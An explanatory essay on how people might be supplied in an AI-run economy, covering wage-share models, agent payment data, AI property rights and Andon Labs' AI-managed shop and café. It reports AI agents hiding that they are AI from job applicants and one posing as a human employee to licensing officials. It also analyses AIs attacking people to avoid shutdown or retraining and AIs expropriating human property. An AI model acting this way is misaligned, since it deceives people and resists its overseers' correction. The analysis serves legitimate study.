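# AI-run economies and the distribution of resources to people

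## What an AI-run economy is and how it could supply people

An AI-run economy is one in which AI systems make most of the decisions about production and trade, regardless of who owns the factories, land and data centres. None exists yet. Economists, AI researchers and some legislators have begun to ask how people would live in one, because most households now live on wages and an AI-run economy would need little human labour.

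For January 2026 the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026), in *Personal Income and Outlays, January 2026*, estimated household income at an annual rate of $26.7 trillion. It breaks down like this:

| Source | $ trillion a year | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for work, including employers' pension and insurance contributions | 16.1 | 60% |
| Interest and dividends | 4.3 | 16% |
| Rent | 1.1 | 4% |
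| Income of business owners | 2.1 | 8% |
| Transfers, nearly all from government | 5.1 | 19% |
| Less: contributions to social insurance | −2.1 | −8% |

Capital income is what people get from owning things, such as interest, dividends and rent. A public transfer is a government payment to a person that is not pay for work. Most US transfers go to the old, the sick and the poor. Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid make up about $4 trillion of the $5.1 trillion total, while unemployment insurance is $37 billion, under 1%. Transfers also depend partly on wages, because social insurance contributions, which come mostly out of pay, equal about two-fifths of transfers from government and other sources. A collapse in wages would therefore hit both the wage and transfer lines of the table.

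A related measure, the labour share, is the part of national income that people receive for work, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) computes as the percentage of output that workers get as compensation. It was 52.9% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low*. The share has been falling for decades, and much of the decline is due to weaker unions and factories moving abroad, so it is poor evidence about AI. In the following quarter, though, output grew at an annual rate of 3.7% while hours worked grew 0.1%, the bureau reported in *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

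### Why full automation would shrink the wage

Capital and labour are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes when one can replace the other. Suppose a baker makes 100 loaves a day with a small oven and 200 with a bigger one. The bigger oven makes her day's work worth more to the owner, and it bakes nothing without her, so she and the oven are complements. Then the owner installs a line that mixes, shapes and bakes 1,000 loaves a day without workers. The baker can still make 100 loaves a day with the small oven, which brings the bakery's sales to 1,100. But if the line could make another 100 for $20 of power and machine time, the owner will not pay her more than $20 for the day, because she and the line are substitutes. With ten lines, the bakery sells 10,100 loaves a day. Her 100 loaves are still worth $20 to the owner, but her share of output has fallen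 from 9% to 1%.

The Yale economist Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works this out for a whole economy. He makes two assumptions about compute, the computing capacity that trains and runs AI systems. For every kind of work, some finite amount of compute can do it; that is his definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). And the stock of compute grows without limit. He then separates bottleneck work, such as growing food, producing energy and moving goods, from supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality. Growth stalls if bottleneck work does not expand too. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed amount without holding anything back. Since the supply of people is fixed in his model, any bottleneck that only people worked on would eventually choke growth, so the economy ends up automating all of them. In the simplest case, where every kind of work is a bottleneck, output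 becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

where $Q$ is the stock of compute, $H_s$ the number of people with skill $s$, $c_s$ the compute it takes to replace one of them, and $A$ the output from a unit of compute. People and compute now add, like the baker and the line, where before AGI they multiplied. A worker earns $A c_s$, the value of the compute that she saves. The labour share is

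$$\frac{\sum_s c_s H_s}{Q + \sum_s c_s H_s}$$

and it falls towards zero as $Q$ grows.

So wages do not vanish. Restrepo finds that on average they would be higher than before AGI, but would no longer grow with the economy. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because the model includes only labour and compute as inputs, not land. Someone on a flat wage would compete for housing with people whose income from compute rises without limit, and the model does not show whether the wage would cover the rent.

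One objection comes from comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two countries gain from trade even when one of them is better at making everything. By this principle, people would specialise in whatever they are least bad at and do well by trading with AIs. Restrepo accepts that people would still trade and earn, but argues that their share of income would shrink. If AIs did half the essential work and people the other half, the AIs' half would grow every year while the people's half stood still, and the economy could not use the surplus. AIs would therefore take on some of the people's half too, just as a large country trading with a tiny one ends up producing both goods itself and setting their relative price.

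The conclusion that the labour share goes to zero depends mostly on the assumption that some amount of compute can replace any worker. Restrepo defends this assumption for jobs with a "human touch" by asking who would refuse a superhuman medical team for a sick child because it lacked empathy. This argument is persuasive for medicine, but less so for work that buyers want because a person does it, such as live sport. If people wanted ever more of such work and accepted no replacement, its price would rise with everyone's income and the labour share would not go to zero.

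The result also includes no date. Restrepo puts the capacity of all computers at about 10^21 operations per second, a 2023 estimate, and that of one human brain at 10^15 to 10^18. By these figures, eight billion brains had at least 8,000 times the capacity of all computers. Software that does a job with less computation than a brain would shorten the wait, but it would also lower the wage by lowering $c_s$.

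### AI agents and the secondary economy

An AI agent is an AI system that acts over many steps towards a goal, using tools such as a browser, a bank card or a message account. An AI-run economy is one in which AI agents make most of the decisions about production and trade. It could look familiar from outside, with AI managers running companies that sell bread and insurance to people. A secondary economy is only a layer of trade among AI agents, partly separate from the economy in which people buy and sell. It could be tiny and sit inside an economy that people run.

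Some people expect trade between AI agents to grow and then separate from the human economy. Trade between a person and an agent has costs that two agents can avoid. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) points out that an agent has no legal identity, so it cannot open a bank account or sign a contract, and that nobody can shame or jail it if it cheats. No person could negotiate the millions of $0.001 purchases that an agent might make in a day. Cards are also too expensive and slow for such purchases. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) cites a flat $0.30 fee on certain US supermarket debit payments, which would take nearly all of a $0.31 payment, and card settlement takes one to three business days. Agents paying each other over a blockchain, a shared ledger that no bank runs, can settle for a fraction of a cent. If that cost gap gets wide enough, agents will trade mostly with agents, much as countries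 trade less with each other when tariffs rise. The two economies might stay formally linked while nearly all new activity happened in the agents' economy.

Adam Smith's observation that specialisation depends on the size of the market counts against this. A city can keep a dentist busy with root canals alone, but a village of a hundred people does not have enough work for any dentist. A joint market of people and AIs is larger than a market of either alone, so everyone in it can specialise further, and both sides would lose something by splitting it.

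Neither argument is conclusive. The fees explain why tiny payments would move elsewhere, but they hardly explain why agents would stop selling to people. At a standard online rate of 2.9% plus $0.30, an airline pays $9 in fees on a $300 ticket, and airlines accept this. The gains from a joint market depend on the relative size of its two sides. While people are most of the market, AI firms need them as customers. If trade among AIs grew to thousands of times the size of the human market, including human customers would add very little for the AI side, and a modest friction could be enough to end trade with people, even though it still mattered enormously to them. People could still trade among themselves if they had kept the land and energy they needed to do so.

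Under present law an agent's earnings belong to some person or company, so a secondary economy in which no human ever bought anything could still pay dividends to people. Xu wants to loosen this link between agents' earnings and human owners. In his design, agents hold their own wallets, bid for compute, negotiate power rates with producers and pay with what they earn, in closed loops that need no human go-between. Such a loop would supply people with nothing unless someone added a way for its goods or income to reach them.

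*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses "permeability" to mean how easily money, goods and shocks pass between the secondary economy and the human one. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that researchers attribute to automated trading programs reacting to one another faster than any person could follow. If purchasing agents caused a similar crash while holding ordinary dollars and buying from ordinary suppliers, the shock would reach shops and pension funds within minutes. If they traded in their own currency, which people could convert only through a supervised exchange, the supervisors could shut the exchange and contain the damage.

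A closed exchange would also stop goods and income from leaving it, so permeability matters for supply as well as stability. Tomašev and colleagues consider a fully sealed agent economy useless. They add that no single actor controls permeability, because it depends on what everyone allows their agents to do. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something is deliberately changed.

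### How much agents trade in late 2026

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* describes AI agents that already have budgets and use them to book travel, reorder stock and buy data or compute for people and firms, and a few agents run small shops. Visa separates purchases that an agent makes for a person, which look like ordinary online shopping and run over card networks, from payments between pieces of software, which are usually well under a dollar.

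Researchers can measure part of software-to-software trade because a payment system called x402 leaves a public record. When an agent asks a server for data, the server replies with a price and the agent sends a signed authorisation. An intermediary called the facilitator checks the authorisation and records the payment on a blockchain. Nearly all the money moves in USDC, a digital token worth one dollar.

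*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain-tracing firm TRM Labs, found $52.7 million in x402 payments since May 2025, spread over 198.9 million transactions. Hodge removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Ordinary scripts can also use x402, so he then tested which payers behaved like agents. The test looked for varied small payments, and its strict version also required months of activity and either more than one seller or an entry in a public register of agents. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of the remaining money came from payers that passed. He estimates that agents move $5,000 to $11,000 a month, about the after-tax income of one or two average Americans.

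In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined whether money in the same system reached outsiders. On Base, the busiest of the blockchains involved, they found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days. In 21% of them the payer and the payee were the same wallet or belonged to a closed loop, and another 64% stayed within a cluster of linked wallets. Independent trade came to between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The range is wide because most recipients are anonymous. Inflating the count costs almost nothing because facilitators pay the transaction fees, and Ling and colleagues estimate that about $356,000 in fees would reproduce all 136.7 million payments.

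These totals probably miss a good deal. Hodge's test classifies an agent that repeatedly buys one service as a script. The totals also leave out purchases over card networks and the work AI does inside companies, where an agent can decide what to make or whom to supply without paying anyone. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) use the title term for economic action spread across people, agents, robots and automated protocols, and they acknowledge that their data do not directly measure how much people have delegated to agents. The secondary economy is tiny, and the extent of AI decision-making in the main economy is largely unmeasured.

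### Four routes and four questions

Output from an AI-run economy could reach people as wages, through ownership, as public transfers, or by an AI's allocation.

People would still earn wages for work they can do for less money than it would take to run AI, and for work that buyers want a person to do. AI agents might do the hiring.

People who own capital receive income from it whether or not anyone needs their work. But households own capital very unequally, and many own almost none. A government can instead hold assets for everyone in a public wealth fund. This is a state-owned investment fund whose returns benefit the public, sometimes through a yearly dividend.

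People can receive public transfers without owning property, but the government must be able to raise the money when wages, now a large part of what it taxes, have shrunk.

In allocation by an AI, an AI system decides who receives how much of a resource. Welfare agencies already automate some such decisions, and Tomašev and colleagues discuss auctions among agents as a way to divide resources fairly. This route can overlap with the others, since an AI might set the size of a transfer that a legislature has voted for. It deserves separate treatment because recipients may have no official, employer or fellow shareholder to argue with.

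Very different schemes for supplying people can be compared by asking what pays for the supply, who decides the amount, what enforces it, and who keeps the rest. An ordinary wage is paid from the firm's sales. The employer and worker agree on the amount, subject to minimum-wage law. Courts enforce payment, and the worker's freedom to leave also gives the firm a reason to pay, because replacing her would take time and money. The firm's owners keep the rest.

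Sales and courts still exist in Restrepo's economy. But when a worker leaves, the firm only has to buy the compute that replaces her, which costs the same as her wage. A shareholder's dividend depends on company law and on directors choosing to pay it, not on a threat to leave, and a pension depends on a legislature continuing to vote for it.

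## An economy owned by AIs

### The ascended economy

The "ascended economy", a thought experiment from 2016, describes how trade could drift away from people through a series of sensible business decisions. Take a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its engineer believes in clean transport, its staff support their families, its shareholders save for old age, and a parent buys one of the cars to drive a child to school. Then software takes over the design work, robots take over assembly and an algorithm replaces the chief executive, because each change raises profit. Later an automated fund buys the shares, and the company switches to selling to firms with driverless ore trucks, which pay more for batteries than car makers do. It still earns a profit, but nobody works there, runs it or buys from it. If this happened everywhere, algorithm-run banks would lend to algorithm-run firms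 that sold only to one another.

An economy owned by AIs could grow without any human customers. Suppose a steel company owns 600 robots and a robot factory owns 400. In a year the steel company makes 1,800 tonnes of steel, and the factory turns it into 300 robots at six tonnes each. The factory gives the steel company 180 of them in exchange for the steel and keeps 120. A tenth of the original robots wear out, so the total rises by 200, and each company ends the year with 20% more robots than it had. The next year they make 20% more steel and 20% more robots. After 25 years, if they have enough ore, land and power, they own about 95,000 robots. Both companies' books balance every year, and statisticians would count the new robots as investment, which is part of GDP, even though people have received no goods from either company.

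Owners who wanted bread would have to slow the loop's growth. If they moved half of each year's extra robots to farming, the loop would grow by 10% a year and reach about 11,000 robots after 25 years. A rival loop that produced nothing for its owners would by then be almost nine times as big.

It is hard to see why anyone would set up a loop like that. Every company starts with human money and sells either to people or to firms that sell to people, and even a long chain of shareholdings should end with a person. Loops could still form by accident. In 2011 two sellers' pricing programs on Amazon drove a book on fly genetics above $20 million, because one program set its price about 27% above the other's and the other set its price just below the first. The only result was an absurd price, which a person could reset. Long supply chains can also gradually reduce how much reaches people. If each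 firm in a chain of 100 wasted 1% of what passed through it, only 37% would reach the customer at the end.

Someone could also create a non-human owner on purpose, say by endowing an AI-run foundation to support mathematics. At first its influence would only match its share of wealth. But suppose it started with 0.1% of all wealth and its holdings grew by 20% a year while everyone else's grew by 10%, because people spend and it mostly reinvests. It would own half of all wealth after about 80 years.

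### Machines that favour their own copies

A loop could also take over an economy that began by serving people. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) model firms that each run one machine on electricity they buy. The AI in each machine splits the machine's output between new machines and goods for people, and copies itself into every machine it makes. People own the firms and the electricity, and decide how much power each machine gets.

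Suppose each machine lasts a year and makes two units of output. The AI that is best for people makes one machine, to replace its own, and one unit of goods. Then a copying error creates an AI that makes 1.1 machines and 0.9 units of goods. If buyers cannot tell the two apart, both get the same power. After 50 years the faulty AI's descendants have multiplied 117-fold, while the good AI has only replaced itself. Further errors that shift output from goods to machines spread in the same way, until the machines make no goods at all.

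By then so many machines share the fixed supply of electricity that each gets just enough to make one copy. An AI that made goods for people would leave fewer copies and die out, so the outcome is stable. People still own all the firms and electricity, but the firms have no goods to sell, and electricity and machines are worth nothing.

Markets can contain the faulty AI when buyers know exactly which AI each machine carries, because they can then pay nothing for machines that have it. A firm that owned such a machine would leave it unplugged, since it would earn 0.9 from its goods and pay 1 for electricity. Competition pushes the power bill up to what a good machine earns.

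The main result is that anything short of exact knowledge fails. Ely and Szentes let buyers see how many machines each AI made, with some random error. A faulty AI is sure to outgrow the good one if

$$h \cdot G(1 + a - h) > 1$$

where $h$ is the number of copies it makes in a generation, $a$ is the largest possible error, and $G(x)$ is the probability that the error is no more than $x$. The second factor is the chance that its reading still looks normal. Suppose errors run up to 5% either way and become steadily rarer towards the extremes. An AI that makes 0.1% too many copies then gives an abnormal reading about once in 5,000 times. Even if buyers scrapped every machine with an abnormal reading, it would gain 0.08% a generation on the good AI.

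The proof assumes that the probability of an error falls to zero at the limits of its range. If errors were spread evenly over the same range, the same AI would give an abnormal reading one time in 100, and it would lose more from being scrapped than it gained. The model also has no timescale. With an advantage of 0.08% a generation, the faulty AI could need almost 900 generations to double its numbers relative to the good one. People in the model cannot rewrite the software in the meantime, although real owners probably could.

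Comparing each copy with the original bit by bit is also a simple remedy for copying errors, and it requires no understanding of what the software does. This check would not help if AIs designed their own successors, because every new design would differ from the old one on purpose, and buyers would again have to judge it by noisy results.

### Would AIs with property trade or fight?

In that model, people end up with nothing even though they own everything. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that letting AIs own property as well would protect people. They consider AIs that are very roughly as capable as humans, can plan, and have goals that people do not share. Under present law, such an AI would belong to the company that made it. The company would want to switch it off or retrain it, the police and courts would back the company, and the AI could foresee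 this.

Salib and Goldstein put the situation in a payoff table. The numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The first number in each cell is what the AIs get and the second is what people get.

| | People attack | People leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AIs leave people alone** | 0; 5,000 | 3,000; 3,000 |

An "attack" is anything that permanently stops the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting down or retraining an AI. If people attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing otherwise. If people leave them alone, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each they would get if neither attacked.

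Four assumptions produce these numbers:

- **Attacking can pay.** The winner of a one-sided attack gets resources that the loser would have used, so it ends up with 5,000 and not 3,000.
- **Attacks are costly.** A one-sided attack shrinks the total from 6,000 to 5,000.
- **Striking beats defending.** A side under attack saves 1,000 if it strikes too and nothing if it does not.
- **Mutual attack costs the most.** It leaves only 2,000 in all.

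The dilemma depends heavily on the advantage of striking over defending. If a side that only defended itself could keep 1,500, it would do better not to strike back, and mutual attack would no longer be the predicted result. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other games might fit and say they chose the hardest one to escape. They treat all people as one player, but note that an AI company gets the benefit of shutting down its own AI while everyone bears the risk of retaliation.

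A right not to be deleted could prevent war between people and AIs, but only under some payoffs. In Salib and Goldstein's version, AIs with this right obey and get 1,500, which they prefer to the 1,000 they would get from war, while people still direct the AIs' work and get 3,500. The arrangement breaks down if a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000. The AIs would still need more than 1,000 to obey, which would leave people with less than the 3,000 they get by leaving AIs alone. People could also withdraw the right whenever it became a burden, and the AIs would know that.

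Salib and Goldstein therefore propose the rights that companies already have: to own property, make contracts and sue for damage. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because a side that broke it could leave no court to sue in. But courts can enforce small deals, such as some computing time in return for a vaccine design. Each deal gains each side 3 in their example. An attack can happen only once, while deals can go on, and after 1,667 of them each side has 5,001, more than an attack could bring. The table becomes:

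| | People attack | People trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000; 1,000 | 5,000; 0 |
| **AIs trade** | 0; 5,000 | over 5,000; over 5,000 |

Peace is now possible but not guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack still does best to attack. If trade is worth 6,000 to each side in the long run, the AIs do better by trading only when they think people are more likely than not to trade too. If it is worth 10,000, a chance above one in six is enough. Salib and Goldstein want to grant the rights early for this reason. While AIs are still weak, people could take everything the AIs produce, so sharing it would be a believable sign that people intend to keep trading.

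The sum of 5,001 also gives a deal in the far future the same weight as one today. Salib and Goldstein write that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that holds only for mild discounting. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000, which is less than 5,000. More realistically, an AI that discounts by 5% a year should value a gain of 1 every year at about 20. For trade with people to be worth as much to it as seizing everything at once, trade would have to bring it at least 5% of the value of that seizure every year.

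People also need something to sell. Trade in land or power plants stops once AIs have bought them, and after that the argument depends on comparative advantage keeping human work useful. Salib and Goldstein concede that the argument fails if energy is the AIs' limiting resource, since people need energy to live.

Peace between people and AIs could still leave people with very little. Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side can expect 40% from war, so it should accept any peace that gives it more. If the AIs instead had a 95% chance of winning, they could expect 76% from war and people could expect 4%, so a peace that left people with 5% would be stable. As the AIs' chance of winning approaches certainty, the share that people would have to accept approaches zero. Salib and Goldstein suggest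 keeping war damaging, for instance with an emergency system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips. Even then, the model gives the share to people as a single player, and a person with nothing to trade has no claim on it.

### People as retirees

People would not have to trade with AIs if they could live on what they already own. When AIs first got property, people would hold nearly all the land, shares and power plants. They could live comfortably, like retirees, while AIs did the work and gradually acquired most of the new wealth. People's share of the economy might fall from 100% to 1%, but if the economy grew a thousandfold, they would be ten times as rich.

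The usual precedent is Europe's landed aristocracy. It lost its dominance during the Industrial Revolution, but many aristocrats stayed rich or grew richer by investing in industry, because most industrial wealth was newly created rather than taken from their estates. The comparison is encouraging for people who already own assets. It is less encouraging for households that rent their homes and have no savings, and for their children.

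The economist Robin Hanson described an earlier version of this scenario in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). Its workers are "ems", software copies of particular human brains. They can copy themselves so cheaply that wages fall to about what it costs to run one, which is too little for a human to live on. Humans retire on their investments in an economy that doubles within weeks or months, and those without assets, insurance or charity may starve. Hanson expects ems to respect human property because they depend on the same courts and markets to keep peace among themselves. But he thinks this era might last only one or two calendar years, so the protection might be brief.

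Falling wages would affect any AI that sold its own work. If a copy costs $20 a month to run and anyone can start another one, the price of its work tends towards $20 a month, leaving the AI nothing to save. Limits on copying could keep its wages higher. Without them, AIs would acquire property slowly and people would keep owning nearly everything. That would be good for the retirees, but it would weaken Salib and Goldstein's argument, because an AI that owns almost nothing has little to lose by fighting.

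### Gifts from AIs

An AI with property might also give it away. Suppose a customer tips a robot that fetches coffee, and the robot's only goal is to do as much good for people as possible. It might buy a coffee for a homeless man. If it knew that it understood people's values imperfectly, it would more likely give the money to a charity run by the best-informed AIs, who would spend it on whatever they thought helped people most. If every AI did the same, the charity would become a second, unelected government, and paying an AI would amount to paying that government a voluntary tax.

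Tips would not support many people. Ten million robots that each collected $5 a day in tips would raise about $18 billion a year, well under 1% of the $5.1 trillion in transfers that Americans receive now. Wages would matter more. A café might even have to pay such a robot to stay, because the robot could otherwise do more good digging wells in a poor country. But if the robot's wage fell to its running costs, it would have nothing to donate.

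These gifts depend entirely on the AIs' own goals. A recipient who thought the charity had chosen badly would have no vote and no contract to enforce. The arrangement is therefore only as reliable as AI alignment, meaning success in giving AIs the goals that people intended. This is a reason to let AIs manage money only on behalf of human owners until people can check those goals reliably. But such a rule would be hard to enforce, since three friends could found a non-profit and tell its AIs to spend the money however the AIs thought best.

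### Could AIs tax people out of their property?

Contracts and investments are only as safe as the law that protects them. If eight billion people shared the world with trillions of AIs that did all the work and had a say in making the law, the AIs could legally take people's wealth by passing a land tax based on the most profitable use of each site. If a data centre operator would pay $20,000 a month for the space that a family's flat takes up, and the tax took most of that, few families could pay it from their investments. A tax on energy or raw materials could have the same effect, and people would starve even though the tax applied to AIs too.

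Denying AIs the vote would help, but Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have political rights. They oppose a right for AIs to copy themselves without oversight, because the copies could soon outnumber people, and they suggest forbidding AIs to buy political influence. They also worry about the opposite danger, that human governments might tax AIs until the AIs' property rights meant nothing. They think governments would hold back, as they mostly do with foreign companies and immigrants who cannot vote, because extortionate taxes would destroy profitable trade. But this incentive protects only those with something to sell, so it would not protect people who live on dividends, such as retirees, from AI legislators.

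Today's retirees are in a similar position. Workers do not vote to confiscate their savings, but they have reasons not to: they expect to grow old themselves, they care about their parents, and they would find it hard to organise against a generation with so much money and influence. AIs would not grow old as humans do or have human parents, and they could probably organise more easily than human workers can.

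There are serious replies to this objection. AIs would have different goals and compete with one another, and a majority among them could later become a minority. An AI unsure of its future strength has a reason to defend property in general, because a rule that allowed one group's property to be taken could later be used against it. AIs could then police one another under laws descended from present ones, much as people do now. They could also gain little from expropriation. If people owned 1% of an economy that grew 20% a year, seizing that share would gain the AIs about as much as 20 days of growth. Rich countries could take the farmland of groups like the Amish, but they leave them alone.

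But the fear of setting a precedent is weaker when the victims are easy to tell apart from everyone else. For example, a law that applied only to biological humans could never apply to an AI. Salib and Goldstein cite a case from the historian Pieter Emmer, in which the Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent, took all their assets and used the money to find more victims. Lenders could not recover their loans from merchants in prison, and foreigners became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants, but this damage to trade did not stop the Inquisition.

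The comparison with 20 days of growth also works only for things that growth can replace. AIs could make more robots but not more land in a given place, and they might want the land under people's homes more than any other part of the 1%. The replies seem strongest in the early years, when people still own a great deal and no group of AIs can be sure of staying dominant.

### The law in 2026

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Companies have it but AIs do not, so an AI's earnings still belong to its owner.

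Several US states have moved to deny legal personhood to AI. Idaho did so in 2022 and Utah in 2024, in laws that also deny it to animals and features of the landscape. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would go further by declaring AI systems non-sentient and barring them from owning property, holding financial accounts or serving as company directors and officers. By contrast, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2017 to consider making advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage, but the EU never turned this into law.

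Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires directors to be natural persons, but an AI can already run a company in practice if the human directors follow its advice. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, that humans would own and AIs would run. An A-corp could own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. The human owner would give an AI manager a secure digital certificate, without which no contract or payment would bind the A-corp. The manager could pass limited permissions on to other AIs.

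Liability is the main reason for the proposal. Arbel and colleagues imagine a home assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and consults AIs from several other companies. Months later the FBI arrives, because the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Nobody can tell which AI was responsible, or even how many AIs there were. With A-corps, a court could trace the action to a certificate, take the A-corp's money, and pursue its human owners if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

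Arbel and colleagues expect competition to improve A-corps over time. Those that trust the wrong AIs with their assets would run out of money and computing power, while the survivors would guard their resources and avoid fines. The same competition could work against the owners, because an A-corp that paid large dividends would have less to reinvest than one that paid none, and would tend to grow more slowly. Owners would need enough control to insist on being paid, even when their A-corp's managers had good business reasons to refuse.

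The two proposals differ mainly in who keeps the profits. An AI with Salib and Goldstein's rights would keep what it earned, while an A-corp's profits would belong to its human shareholders. The Ohio bill's ban on AI managers would block A-corps even though people would own them. Where A-corps were legal, a person with no shares in one could buy its products or benefit from the taxes it paid, but would have no claim on its profits.

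## AI agents that hire and pay people

People who own no shares in an AI-run company could still earn wages from it. AI agents have already hired a few people, and the best-documented cases come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that puts agents in charge of small businesses to test what the agents can do.

The lab started with vending machines. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on Project Vend, an experiment in which an agent called Claudius ran a vending machine in Anthropic's office. Claudius lost money at first and once insisted that it was a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's staff also talked it into steep discounts, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). After the engineers added more agents, including an AI chief executive named Seymour Cash, the business made a profit and expanded to Anthropic's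 offices in New York and London.

By August 2025 the lab had seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Their agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay the lab's staff to order and restock, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). On a very small scale, an AI was paying people for work with money from its own sales. A vending machine is an easy business to run, with no shop lease or sales staff, but another of the lab's machines went bankrupt after reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* talked its agent into giving away all its stock, as Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports.

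### A shop in San Francisco

In 2026 the lab moved on to a business that needs staff. It signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month on a shop in Cow Hollow, an expensive part of San Francisco. It gave Luna, an agent running on a Claude model, $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and make a profit. Luna designed the brand, set prices and opening hours, and found decorators through Yelp. The shop, Andon Market, opened in April and sells books, candles, games and mugs.

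Luna advertised for staff on LinkedIn, Indeed and Craigslist and interviewed applicants by phone. It did not always tell them that it was an AI. It told a lab employee that saying so "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". When one applicant pointed out that Luna's camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face, according to *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, bzh.life's Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

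Some applicants therefore did not know who would be giving them orders. But Andon Labs, not Luna, employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protection, Fortune (2026) reports. Because an AI has no legal personhood, Luna could not have signed an employment contract, and the lab had to sign the lease. Lab staff also approve large purchases and arrange the pay when Luna cancels someone's shift, according to Moneywise. Workers earn $22 to $24 an hour, a few dollars above the city's minimum wage, without health insurance. The wage figure comes from Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on *The New York Times*.

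The shop's sales do not cover these wages. In May, Luna put the running costs at about $14,300 a month and revenue at $6,000 to $8,000. Rent takes $7,500 of the costs, and the remaining $6,800 would pay for about 300 hours of work a month at $23 an hour if the shop spent nothing on stock. Customers were covering about half of the running costs, and the lab's $100,000 covered the rest. Luna calculated that the shop needed to take about $500 a day to break even, but it was taking $200 to $270.

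After five months the balance had fallen to $61,186, according to The Indian Express' *In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *TIME*. This is a loss of nearly $7,800 a month, in line with Luna's own estimate. At that rate the remaining money will last about eight months, but the lease has more than two years left. A reporter from the news site SFGATE who visited in September found no customers.

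### The dismissal of a late employee

In August 2026 Andon Labs announced that Luna had dismissed an employee, which the lab believed was the first time an AI boss had fired someone. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Perrigo (2026), in *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, presented the dismissal as an early glimpse of life under an AI boss.

Months earlier, after a question from the lab, Luna had written a staff handbook. Under its rules, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a written warning, and further lateness to fewer hours or dismissal. The handbook then dropped out of Luna's working memory. When the employee wrote one morning that they would arrive at 10:45, Luna answered that this was no problem because the shop was always quiet before 11. The employee clocked in at 11:08. On a Sunday when they were working alone, the employee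 opened the shop 68 minutes late, according to Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?*.

The lab eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules. Luna found the handbook and recommended a verbal warning because it had no record of an earlier formal step. A lab employee then told Luna that there had already been several conversations about lateness and asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's two founders, later admitted that this was a leading question. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out (Stan, 2026, *The AI store manager fired its first human*).

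So the lab made this decision at least as much as Luna did. Stan reports months of warnings and extra training, while Mint reports that Luna excused each late arrival. Either way, Luna took no contractual step until the lab intervened, and Petersson thinks a human boss would have dismissed the worker much sooner. In Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), another employee called the work "the easiest job I've ever had".

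Luna's leniency is pleasant for the staff, but it is one reason the shop cannot pay for itself. The shop loses sales when it opens an hour late, and Luna's scheduling mistakes once closed it for several days. Without the lab's money, the workers' easy jobs would have lasted only a few months. Petersson expects later models to be stricter, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals, and he worries about letting more ruthless models dismiss people. A more capable manager would be more likely to earn enough to pay wages, but it would also be better at finding ways to run the shop with fewer people.

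### A café in Stockholm

Andon Labs opened a second business in Stockholm in April 2026. One of its staff told Euronews (2026) that the aim was partly to see which ethical questions come up when an AI employs people. An agent named Mona secured the permits, planned the menu and found suppliers. It also advertised for baristas, screened CVs, interviewed applicants by phone and made the offers. Like Luna, Mona was not open about being an AI. It posed as a lab employee when it applied for an alcohol licence because it expected officials to give priority to a human.

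The café had a budget of a little over $21,000. By May it had sold about $5,700 worth of coffee and other goods and had less than $5,000 left, though much of the money went to one-time set-up costs, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *The barista is human* (2026). The lab hoped the losses would level out.

Mona's café had still not made a profit by November. Tuutti (2026) reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café made fewer than ten sales on most days. On many days, its revenue was no more than the bill for Mona's tokens, the small chunks of text that AI companies charge for. If nine customers spent $6 each, for example, the token bill could use up the whole $54, leaving nothing for coffee beans, rent or a barista.

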